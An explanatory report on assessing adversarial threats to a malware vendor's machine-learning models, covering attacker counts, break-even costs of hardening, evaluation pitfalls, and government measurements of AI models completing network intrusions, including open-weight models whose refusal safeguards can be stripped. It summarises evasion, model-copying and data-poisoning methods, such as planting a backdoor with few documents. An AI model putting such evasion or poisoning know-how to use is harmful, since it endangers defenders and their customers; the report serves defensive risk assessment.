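| Number of attackers | Independent, q = 1% | Shared defence, q = 0 or 2% |
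|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

With a shared defence, the risk can't rise above 50%, the probability that the defence is weak. If it is weak, the first few hundred attackers will almost certainly include one who succeeds, so more attackers add little risk. They add none if the defence is unbreakable.

The vendor may reduce the risk more by spending its money on finding and fixing the flaw than on reducing the number of people who could exploit it. With 100 attackers and a shared defence, halving the number of attackers reduces the risk from 43% to 32%, while halving the probability that the defence is weak reduces it to 22%.

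Real defences can fall between weak and unbreakable, but any uncertainty about a value of q that the attackers share has a similar effect, so using the average q in the independent formula overstates the risk. Cooperation between attackers can make the formula understate the risk, because people who share their failed attempts may succeed where each would have failed alone.

A year without a theft is also evidence that the defence is strong. The probability that it is weak falls from 50% to about 12% if 100 attackers try and all fail, but only to about 47% if 5 do. The vendor has to be sure that nobody succeeded, though, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

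### When one success is a disaster

The probability of at least one success is the right number to use when the vendor cannot undo the damage. Stolen weights are an example, because the owner cannot get every copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The theft of confidential training records, or of a key that opens every copy of a product, is also irreversible.

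For many other attacks, only the rate of success matters. A malware-detection vendor, for example, expects some malicious files to get through every day and plans for it. The expected number of successes a year is n × q if each attacker can succeed at most once a year. With 100 attackers and an average q of 1%, the vendor should expect one success a year, whether or not the attackers rely on the same weakness.

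A shared weakness makes the results more uneven. If the defence is equally likely to be unbreakable or weak, half of cases have no successful attacks and the other half have an average of two. A vendor that budgets for the average should also keep a reserve.

The vendor and its customers may also need different numbers. One ransomware file in 10,000 getting through adds little to the vendor's error rate, but it may be a disaster for the customer whose network it encrypts. The vendor's claims to that customer should include the probability that at least one attack on the customer succeeds in a year.

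### People who find attacks and people who use them

These calculations count people who can carry out the whole attack themselves. Once someone publishes the method, many more people can use it. For example, RAND scores amateurs 1 for finding and exploiting a zero-day, but 3 for exploiting a flaw on machines that lack the available patch.

Suppose that only five groups can find a reliable way past the vendor's static model, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so in a year. The probability that at least one succeeds within five years is 22%. If that group then publishes a list of strings like the one that defeated Cylance's detector, 10,000 criminals might use it the same week. The number of groups able to find an attack affects how soon it appears, but doesn't limit how many people can use it afterwards.

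The assessor therefore needs two counts, one of the people who can find an attack and one of the people who can repeat it, to match the separate scores for finding and repeating. If many users can repeat an attack, the vendor can reduce the harm by fixing the problem quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". If the vendor needs a month to get a fix onto its customers' computers, the larger count applies for that month.

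More people may be able to steal know-how than to use it. An amateur may overhear a new method for training large models, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that using it takes computing power, data and engineers. This is only partial protection, because the thief can sell the secret to a company that has those resources.

### Why a count expires

A count can become wrong even if the vendor changes nothing. A leak gives more people access. When someone publishes an attack, people who could never have found it can use it. An open-weight release can do both, since it may give attackers a better surrogate model and an assistant with skills they lack.

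The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that an open-weight release cannot be reversed. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer loses these options, and users can often remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

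RAND's scores are two years old and are probably out of date too. RAND lists distillation as a way to steal a model's abilities and gave it a score of only 2 for OC3 and OC4, but noted that this could change very rapidly. If Anthropic's February 2026 allegations are correct, three companies have since used distillation on a large scale.

### AI systems that supply the missing skill

AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete alone by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). At the slower rate, the length almost triples in a year, and at the faster rate it grows almost sixfold. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both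 trends.

Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models solved nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure how good those models are. AISI also limited how much text the models could process for each task, so the results understate what they could do with a higher limit.

Attackers can avoid the safeguards on closed models by using open-weight models, but these are less capable. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the tests, and the models were cheaper. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as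 far.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, did better than GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its American counterpart, tested the model on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The first closed model to complete it did so only in April of that year.

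One success in ten is still well below the six or seven in ten that the best closed models achieved. On another test, of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the most capable models gained full control an average of 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did. The time between a closed model's first success and an open model's therefore understates how far open models lag in what they can do reliably.

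That simulated network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had left a route for attackers. AISI then built a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger controls and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

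Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, which may be the time of its fastest run.

Either way, the time and money needed are within the limits of RAND's amateur class, which are several days and $1,000. The $10,000 budget of an OC2 attacker would pay for about 59 runs at $168 each. These runs would not be independent, since all would target the same network.

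The result does not yet give every amateur the capabilities of a syndicate, partly because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated endpoint protection, the kind of product the malware vendor sells, but had no security team to respond to an attack. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

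According to The Jakarta Post, however, AISI expects that the models can do more than the results show. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that the progress of these models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

The best evidence on the other side is an experiment by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which gave half of 157 participants access to AI models and set all of them hacking challenges. On complete attacks, the differences between the groups were mostly too small to be statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. This may mean AI helps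 the least skilled most, but the evidence is weak.

The experiment, which measured how much a model helps a person, ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with models that are now old, and half of the participants who had AI ran into refusals. AI may therefore have added little to most attackers' skills in 2025 and may add far more now, at least for someone who can get a current model without its safeguards. The size of the change is uncertain because AISI tested what models do alone and did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker.

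None of these tests required a model to build a surrogate or poison training data. But AISI's tasks include reverse engineering, the main skill needed to attack the vendor's static model. If AI lets a merely proficient attacker do this work, the attack's score will fall and the number of people who can find it will rise. If that number rose from 5 to 100, and each person still had a 1% chance, the yearly risk would rise from 4.9% to as much as 63%.

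To allow for this, the assessor can carry out the capability step three times. The first count assumes that attackers have only their own skills. The second, which applies today, assumes that every attacker also has the best open-weight model available. The third assumes that they have the best closed model without its safeguards, and is a rough forecast of what the second count may become in four to seven months. It is rough because AISI warns that open models may not repeat the latest jumps in capability. Since open models may catch up with closed ones in as little as four months, the vendor should repeat the count at least that often.

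### Events that should reopen an assessment

Some events should reopen the assessment before the next scheduled count:

- Training data, parameters, signatures or design documents leak, or the vendor finds that an intruder could have copied them.
- Someone who knows an important secret leaves the company, especially on bad terms.
- Someone publishes an attack on this product or a similar one, or a tool that makes a known attack easier to use.
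- A developer releases an open-weight model that would make a good surrogate, or a public dataset appears that resembles the vendor's training data.
- An AI model, open or closed, completes a task that the assessor had assumed only experts could do.
- The price of an attack falls sharply, for example because a capable model becomes much cheaper to run.
- The vendor starts offering free trials, raises its query limits, shows more detailed scores or begins to collect training data from a new source.
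- The vendor retrains a model, replaces a layer of the product or finds that customers have not installed a fix.
- The product gains a customer whom criminals or a foreign state particularly want to attack.
- An attack succeeds, or comes close, and the attacker belongs to a class that the assessor had ruled out.

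## Deciding whether a hardened model is worth its cost

The number of attackers affects what share of a model's inputs are attacks. Suppose the malware vendor's cloud model checks 100 million files a year, and each attacker submits 1,000 altered ones. Attacks make up 0.005% of the files if there are 5 attackers and 0.1% if there are 100. The vendor could harden the model, but hardened models cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary files.

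Raff and colleagues argue that most firms should not accept the drawbacks of a hardened model. They think few attackers have the access that a strong attack needs, those who have it can usually do the same harm more easily in other ways, and cheaper measures deal with much of the remaining risk.

### Nine combinations of attack and access

They support this with a grid of three types of attack and three levels of access. Each cell has a verdict and an estimate of p, the share of a model's inputs that are attacks:

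| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic (p near 0) | Unrealistic (p near 0) | Impractical (p near 0) |
| Copying the model or extracting its data | Solvable (p low) | Solvable (p low) | Impractical (p near 0) |
| Evasion | Realistic (p low) | Realistic (p medium) | Impractical (p near 0) |

A "realistic" attack is one that an attacker could reasonably expect to succeed, so a hardened model would be an important defence. "Solvable" attacks are possible, but other techniques can greatly reduce the risk. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the firm is negligent, and "impractical" ones need so much information that they would not be worthwhile for the attacker.

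The white-box column is based on the assumption that an attacker with that much access has better options. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily edit the patient's record. A malware author can use a packer, a common tool that hides a program's contents, instead of studying the detector's model.

Evasion is realistic with less access because the attacker may only need to submit inputs and see the results. Raff and colleagues still expect many attempts to fail, citing transfer experiments by Richards and colleagues in which grey-box attacks succeeded 33% of the time or less.

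They say attacks on the privacy of training data can be solved with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that a model's answers reveal little about any one record. They doubt that copying a model is worthwhile, since the thief could build one instead and a copy will never be better than the original. They consider poisoning unrealistic because firms can check where their data comes from, and an attacker who has to change a lot of data could probably use the time better.

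### The break-even point

Raff and colleagues also compare the expected cost of errors per input for an ordinary model and a hardened one. The ordinary model has accuracy A, which hardening reduces by z. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a.

| Model | Cost from ordinary inputs | Cost from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) | c_a p |
| Hardened | c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) | c_a p(1 − A + z) |

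The table assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. It also assumes that attacks have no effect on the hardened model, so its error rate is the same on attacked inputs as on any others.

Hardening therefore saves c_a p(A − z) on attacks and adds c_n(1 − p)z in ordinary errors. It pays when the saving is larger, which means when:

p > c_n z / (c_a(A − z) + c_n z)

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and hardening lowers that to 90%. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, hardening is worthwhile when more than 5.3% of inputs are attacks. If it does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.056%, or one input in 1,800.

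These thresholds come from the paper's first equation, because the second leaves out a z and the third has a minus sign where there should be a plus. The paper's result for equal costs, Ap = z, is still correct.

### Hardened models that still fail

No known method of hardening stops every attack. Let r be the share of attacked inputs that the hardened model gets wrong. Its cost from attacks is then c_a p r, and hardening pays when:

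p > c_n z / (c_a(1 − r) + c_n z)

If r is 0.4, the threshold rises to 7.7% at equal costs and to 0.083% when an attack costs 100 times as much.

For image classifiers, measured values of z and r are available. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones, matching the architecture where possible. The table puts the averages into the formula:

| Images and attack | Accuracy lost (z) | Attacked images misclassified (r) | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, attack costs 100 times as much |
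|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, weaker attack | 3.5 points | 24% | 4.4% | 0.046% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger attack | 7.6 points | 47% | 12.4% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet | 8.5 points | 53% | 15.4% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.5 points | 68% | 35.2% | 0.54% |

A loss of 5 points is therefore on the low side for images. The losses are approximate, because about half of the comparisons used a similar architecture when nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The averages also include older models, whereas a firm would choose one of the best. The most robust model in the stronger CIFAR-10 test misclassified 25% of attacked images and was 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. At equal costs, this gives a threshold of 7.3%.

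A firm should not take r from the paper that introduces a defence. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes a published defence that was 92% accurate on ordinary inputs. He changed one character in the attack, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%. With r at 95% and z still at 5 points, hardening would be worthwhile at equal costs only if at least half of all inputs were attacks.

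### What hardening costs a malware detector

The formula needs two changes for a malware detector. Attackers alter only malicious files, so if the false-alarm rate stays the same, p can be the share of malware that someone has altered to evade the detector. And some attacks on the ordinary model fail. If s is the share that succeed, hardening saves only s − r, and the threshold becomes:

p > c_n z / (c_a(s − r) + c_n z)

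Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, measure the effects of hardening a Windows malware detector that its operator retrains every month. One of their attacks, MalGuise, uses only the detector's score and rewrites parts of a program without changing what it does. It got 13% of malicious files past the ordinary detector. Hardening on altered versions of recent malware reduced this to 5% and lowered the detection rate on unaltered malware by at most 4 percentage points.

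Malware that gets through probably does a customer about the same damage whether or not its author altered it, so it is reasonable to count both kinds of miss equally. On that assumption, hardening that lowers the detection rate by 4 points would be worthwhile only if at least a third of all malware used this attack. A more thorough version, which also hardened the detector on older malware, reduced the attack's success to 3% but lowered the detection rate by 32 to 44 points. It would be worthwhile only if at least three-quarters of all malware used the attack.

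The result is different for an attacker with full access to the model. Li and colleagues also tested a white-box attack, which succeeded every time against the ordinary detector. The best defence against the attack's stronger form cut its success rate to about 9%, but lowered the detector's performance by 10 to 16 points. If all errors are equally harmful, that defence is worth using when more than 10% to 15% of malware uses the attack. However, the attack changes the numbers that the model receives, not the file, and an attacker might not be able to build a working program that produces those numbers.

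Hardening against one attack did not reliably protect against the other. Detectors hardened against MalGuise still failed against the white-box attack every time. *REPLICANT* (2026) reported a better result: hardening reduced the success rate of the attack used in training to 9.9% and that of an attack not used in training to 16.3%. Hardening lowered F1, a score that reflects both missed malware and false alarms, by 3.1 or 5.6 points, depending on the method. A vendor should therefore calculate r separately for each attack named in its security claim.

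Hardening may not always reduce accuracy. *RoMA* (2025), a hardened model that identifies who is behind a piece of malware, was also more accurate on unaltered files than the models its developers compared it with. If that result holds elsewhere, z would be zero or negative, and training would be the only remaining cost.

### Adding the cost of training

Raff and colleagues say that hardening can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. In experiments by Li and colleagues, most hardened versions took only 3 to 4.5 times as long to train as the ordinary model, which took 0.24 hours on one graphics card. The more thorough defence against MalGuise took 76.8 times as long, almost entirely because the researchers had to generate so many altered files.

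The formula works in costs per input, so a firm has to spread the extra training cost, D, over the N inputs that the model handles before the next retraining. Hardening then pays when:

p > (c_n z + D/N) / (c_a(1 − r) + c_n z)

Suppose an ordinary error costs $1, a successful attack costs $100 and hardening adds $50,000 to the cost of training, with z and r still at 0.05 and 0.4. If the model handles 10 million inputs, the threshold rises only from 0.083% to 0.092%. If it handles 100,000, the threshold rises to 0.92%. Training cost therefore matters most to firms that run few inputs through a model or retrain it often.

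### Eight cases

Raff and colleagues then look at eight documented cases, most of them from MITRE's catalogue, and ask what would have helped:

| Case | What happened | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's malware detector | Researchers added harmless strings to malware | A hardened model, one of the few workable options |
| Translation service | Researchers copied a model for one pair of languages | None, since copying the full service would take over 5,000 such attacks |
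| Facial-recognition service | A badly configured server exposed training data and code | Better basic security, with a hardened model as a second defence |
| Printed patch on a hat | The patch stopped a system from recognising the wearer's face | Crop out the patch or have a person check |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Researchers trained a surrogate using data that the filter left in emails | None in particular, because other layers still worked |
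| Chinese tax office | Criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to invoice for $77 million | Fingerprints, or registration in person and a cryptographic key |
| Search results | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results, which Microsoft denied | None |
| Voice recognition | Researchers played a sound that made the system accept the wrong speaker | Accept calls only from registered devices |

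They recommend a hardened model in only two cases, one where customers could take the product apart and one where the firm had already exposed its data. Both gave outsiders the white-box access that the grid lists as impractical.

The cases show that a simpler remedy often exists, but they are poor evidence of how often attacks happen. A firm may never notice a successful evasion, or may notice it and not tell anyone. Raff and colleagues found no cases of black-box or grey-box poisoning. They suggest this is because such attacks are difficult, but some may have gone unnoticed.

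### Cheaper measures

Several measures can reduce p without changing how accurate the model is:

- **Signed data.** The firm signs each training example together with its label, so an attacker has to poison new data, and the firm can go back to an earlier version.
- **Restricted queries.** The firm requires a credit card or a security key before anyone can use the model, or adds hand-written rules that an attacker also has to get past.
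- **Audits.** Experts carefully label a random sample of inputs, which shows how many could be attacks.
- **Retraining.** The firm replaces the model every few months, so that an attack may stop working before the attacker can make much use of it.

The firm can use an audit to estimate p. If experts check n random inputs and find no attacks, the firm can be about 95% confident that p is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 5.3% takes about 60 inputs, and ruling out 0.083% takes about 3,600. This calculation assumes that the experts recognise every attack, but some altered files are designed to look harmless.

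The evidence for retraining is weaker. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a model that Gmail uses to identify an attached file's type and send it to the right malware scanner. Attacks allowed to change 10 bytes of a file worked 90% of the time on the version of the model they were developed on, and 35% of the time on a retrained version. But an attacker who trained several surrogate models and fooled them all at once regained much of the lost success rate.

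These measures suit the malware vendor's cloud model better than its static model, because the vendor cannot limit or audit what customers do on their own computers.

### Attackers change their behaviour

The break-even formula treats p as fixed, although attackers respond to a model's weaknesses. Suppose 0.01% of the files a detector checks are attacks and the threshold is 0.083%, so hardening is not worthwhile. If someone then publishes an easy attack, p could rise to 1% within weeks, which is 12 times the threshold. A vendor that waits for its audits to find the attacks before hardening its model will not have the hardened model ready when it needs it.

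Hardening can also change p. The formula understates the benefit if some attackers give up, but overstates it if they switch to another method, such as a packer, and do the same damage. In the second case, hardening may save nothing. The possibility of switching is the best argument for the position of Raff and colleagues, and it means a firm should test the whole product before paying to harden one model. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) describes a way to account for attackers' responses in training by modelling the interaction between attacker and defender.

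### Weak points in the grid

The values in the grid are the researchers' judgements about an average company, and they are too vague for the formula. A "low" p could be 0.01% or 1%, which are on opposite sides of the 0.083% threshold. The researchers also rate the risk as close to zero whenever p is close to zero, even where they list the cost of an attack as large. But if one attack costs 10,000 times as much as an ordinary error, hardening is worthwhile even if only one input in 120,000 is an attack.

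The conclusion about poisoning looks less secure than it did, because it assumes that an attacker has to change a lot of data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 documents. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) added altered malware with false labels to a malware classifier's training data. These files made up 0.5% of the data but raised the share of altered malware that evaded the retrained classifier from 26.1% to 92.8%.

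An outsider would still have to get the false labels accepted. That may be possible if the vendor uses its current detector to help label new files, because malware that evades the detector could enter the training data labeled as harmless. Signatures would not help, since the vendor would be signing the wrong label. This risk is a reason to check labels more carefully rather than to buy a model hardened against evasion.

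The doubts about model theft also need revising. If Anthropic's allegations are correct, three AI companies thought copying a competitor's model was worth millions of queries. Differential privacy protects individual training records, but neither it nor hardening against evasion stops someone from copying what a model can do, so the defence has to come from limits on queries and accounts.

The weakest part of the grid is the white-box column. Raff and colleagues expect attackers to have white-box access mainly after a break-in, but attackers normally have it when a firm ships a model to customers or releases it publicly. Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters, so Nasr and colleagues could work out an attack on their own computers. Changing 13 bytes of a file was enough to fool the model in 90% of cases.

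Google then changed the model that Gmail uses so that it no longer matches the public one. Even an attacker with a lot of resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against the new defence. Nasr and colleagues wanted only to ensure that the model was "no longer the weakest link", not to make it resist every attack. A firm that cannot justify full hardening may still be able to justify a defence like this.

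### Firms that should consider hardening

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for three groups. Governments and their suppliers face foreign states that can try many kinds of attack at once. Financial institutions face constant attacks because the rewards are high. Companies that supply models to other firms may give an attacker a way to reach all their customers. These organisations should work out which of their models are most at risk, harden those, and improve the processes around them. Defences designed for a specific problem can be stronger and cheaper than general ones, and the paper cites malware detection as an example.

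They also concede that their advice will become outdated. As a firm improves its ordinary security, other attacks become harder, and attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest option left. They therefore want every company to include hardening in at least its long-term plans.

The malware vendor is one of the exceptions because it supplies a model to its customers. For the static model, it should estimate the cost of a hardened version now, starting with protection against added strings and sections, since these attacks are easy to repeat. For the cloud model, it can begin with query limits and an audit of about 3,600 files, then harden the model if the attacks found exceed the break-even point.

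## What a laboratory test does and does not show

The vendor's break-even point depends on how often attacks succeed, and most published success rates come from laboratory evaluations. These test a model on prepared data, separately from the system it will be part of and the attackers it will face. A test overstates the danger if it gives the attacker data, gradients or queries that no outsider has. (A gradient shows how much each small change to an input would raise the model's error, and calculating it normally requires access to the model's parameters.) A test overstates safety if it uses attacks that predate the defence, unaltered files, or a model isolated from the rest of its product.

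A single test can overstate what an attacker can do in one respect and understate it in another. Suppose the malware vendor gives its testers the cloud model's parameters but lets them use only an attack published in 2020. The testers then have more access than any customer, but they can't choose their attack as a criminal could. Nobody can tell from the resulting success rate which error is larger.

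### Mistakes in thirty security papers

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences over ten years for ten common mistakes. The papers all used machine learning for tasks such as malware detection. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third present, and gave the paper the benefit of any doubt. The reviewers agreed closely before these discussions, with a score of 0.832 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

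Two of the ten mistakes matter most here. A "lab-only evaluation" tests a system only in the laboratory, without discussing its practical limits. An "inappropriate threat model" ignores attacks on the learning system itself. Each was at least partly present in more than half of the papers. Every paper contained at least three mistakes, and the text discussed the problem in only 22% of cases.

The reviewers chose the papers as representative examples, so these shares may not hold for the whole field, and the papers are now old. But the people who wrote them largely accepted the criticism. Of the 49 who answered a survey, 92% agreed that lab-only evaluations are common in security research.

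Arp and colleagues then ran four experiments to see how much such mistakes can change a result:

| Task | Flaw in the laboratory data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting Android malware | Harmless apps came from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores | When all apps came from Google Play, detection fell from 96% to 85% for one detector and from 88% to 73% for another |
| Finding flaws in program code | Some memory sizes appeared almost only in safe code | A simple model found 96% of the flaws, while a neural network 18 times its size found 82% |
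| Identifying a program's author | Many programmers pasted the same unused code into all their entries | Removing unused code from the test files cut accuracy by 48% |
| Detecting network intrusions | The simulated attack caused an obvious surge in traffic | Merely counting packets caught 99.6% of malicious traffic, while a complex detector caught 88% |

In the Android experiment, one of the strongest signs of a harmless app was that it contained the web address of Google Play. The detector had partly learned which app store an app came from. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because ten of every eleven apps were harmless, so that figure hardly showed the problem.

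Nobody in these four experiments tried to evade the models, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about attacks. But attack success rates are measured on the same kind of data. A malware author who noticed the Android detector's flaw might get files past it by adding one web address, and a test limited to sophisticated attacks could miss this.

Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found that careful published studies of intrusion detectors, which watch a network for signs of an attack, contradict one another about which algorithm is best. One study ranks the random forest algorithm first, with 99.9% accuracy against 98% for two kinds of neural network, while others rank neural networks first. Le thinks differences in how the researchers ran their tests explain these contradictions better than differences between the algorithms. If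 so, a vendor that quotes its accuracy on one benchmark cannot promise a customer similar accuracy.

### What attackers have been seen to do

Laboratory attackers also differ from real ones. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the same four conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems. Most (63%) studied images, while 5% studied malware, phishing or intrusion detection. The team, which included staff of Meta and Norton, contrasted this research with three cases from industry.

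The first case is Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike a normal user's. Only the fourth examines the content of posts. Researchers often study an attacker who sends a content classifier thousands of variants and observes its outputs. On Facebook, the first layer exists partly to stop such attackers, and those it blocks cannot tell which layer caught them. A test of the content classifier alone would therefore overstate the danger, but the case gives no success rates to show by how much.

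For the second case, the team looked for deliberate attempts to evade detection among phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector had checked hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and gave uncertain results for 9,174 that imitated the most popular targets. Two researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be attempts to confuse the detector. The tricks were simple. For example, 25 pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped images. Some pages used several tricks.

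This is good evidence that simple tricks are common and give a commercial detector trouble, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The sample contained only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, so it excluded any attack good enough to produce a confident wrong answer. The researchers also picked the pages by eye, and gradient-based changes to an image can be too small to see. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out gradients, so the title of their paper is stronger than its evidence.

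The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners needed 320 queries and the fourth-placed team 9,982, but query counts don't measure all the effort involved. The two winners took 42 days, though that overstates their work because they waited to see how their rivals did. One person in third place finished on day 12 with 608 queries. An attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of skilled labour, and one that uses many may take little more than leaving a script running.

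Intrusion detection is perhaps the strongest case for doubting that laboratory attacks matter. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients and normally cannot query it. The properties of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that repeatedly retraining the model makes evasion harder still.

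An attacker without gradients can still search for an attack. In their study of Magika, Gmail's file-type model, Nasr and colleagues considered an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, instead of using gradients to calculate which change to make. This attacker follows much the same strategy as one with gradients. A tester who wants to imitate real attackers should therefore search without gradients.

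### The case for testing against the strongest attacker

Many researchers nevertheless want every defence tested against an attacker who knows everything about it. Arp and colleagues recommend such white-box attacks where possible, citing Kerckhoffs's principle.

Attackers tend to gain access that was meant to be restricted. Researchers managed to query Cylance's model offline, for example, even though the company had encrypted it. A vendor whose security claim assumes that attackers lack some form of access can no longer justify that claim once they get it, and may not know that they have.

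Attacks also improve, and a product may stay in use for years. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and got around seven of them. A customer who had bought one of those seven because of its published results would have been protected only until someone tried a stronger attack.

An attacker with white-box access can do everything that one with black-box access can do, and more, so the best possible black-box attack cannot succeed more often than the best possible white-box attack. A defender who knew that the best possible white-box attack succeeded 5% of the time could therefore ignore what outsiders know, since none of them could succeed more often with the same permitted changes to the input.

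### The case for testing against the likely attacker

The success rate of a white-box attack can be a correct upper bound for weaker attacks and still not be useful. When Li and colleagues tested a Windows malware detector, a white-box attack succeeded every time, while an attack that used only the detector's scores succeeded 13% of the time. A vendor can't use the 100% bound to decide whether 13% is acceptable.

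Testing only against the strongest attacker can also make a firm choose the wrong model. Suppose the malware vendor has two candidates for its cloud layer, with these invented success rates for an attacker:

| Model | White-box attack | Attack with 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 4% |
| B | 60% | 12% |

Model B does better in the white-box test. But if the parameters stay secret and attackers are limited to 200 queries, customers who get it will suffer three times as many successful attacks. The vendor may then spend its remaining budget on reducing the 60%, when better control of trial licences would have done more good.

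Past results give this objection some support. In the same year that seven defences were broken, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) called much of the reported progress against white-box attacks illusory but found real progress against black-box attacks, which white-box results alone would not have shown. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) casts doubt on whether the standard laboratory test, in which researchers alter images from a test set, applies to deployed systems at all, because attackers of those systems have other methods available.

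The underlying disagreement is about what a defence is for. Apruzzese and colleagues hold that security measures exist to raise the attacker's costs, so a defence works if an attack costs more than it brings in. Researchers who test against the strongest attacker usually ask whether a defence can be broken at all, and see little merit in one that fails after a day's computing on rented machines. Both views can be right about the same defence, because a day's computing is too expensive for someone sending a single spam message but trivial for someone stealing from a bank.

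The two camps also agree more than their slogans suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that it is legitimate to study attackers with perfect knowledge. In his talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Nicholas Carlini, who helped write the 2019 guidance in favour of assuming strong attackers, urged colleagues to attack real systems under realistic threat models. He listed malware detection as a field where attackers get almost no queries and know neither the features nor the model.

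The choice of attacker to test against should depend on how the result will be used. Someone who publishes a defence for others to adopt cannot know where others will use it or what will leak, so they should test it against the strongest attacker. A firm deciding what to buy this year first needs the likely attacker's success rate. It should still pay for the white-box test, because the gap between the two rates shows how much more often attacks would succeed if the firm's secrets got out. Where outsiders already have the parameters, as with the vendor's static model, the strongest attacker and the likely one have the same access.

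### When the white-box bound fails

The logical argument is about the best possible white-box attack, but a laboratory test measures only the attacks that its testers tried. Their measured success rate, w, can be far below W, in which case it does not limit B. It fails as a bound most often when a defence hides its gradients, which is known as gradient masking.

A typical white-box attack calculates the gradient, changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the model's error, and repeats. Some defences make the gradient vanish, add random noise to it, or include a step that makes it impossible to calculate. The attack then has no direction to follow and stops. The altered inputs that fool the model still exist, as Carlini and colleagues point out. An attacker can find them, for example, by building a surrogate model with usable gradients and transferring the attack, or by submitting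 many variants and observing the model's answers.

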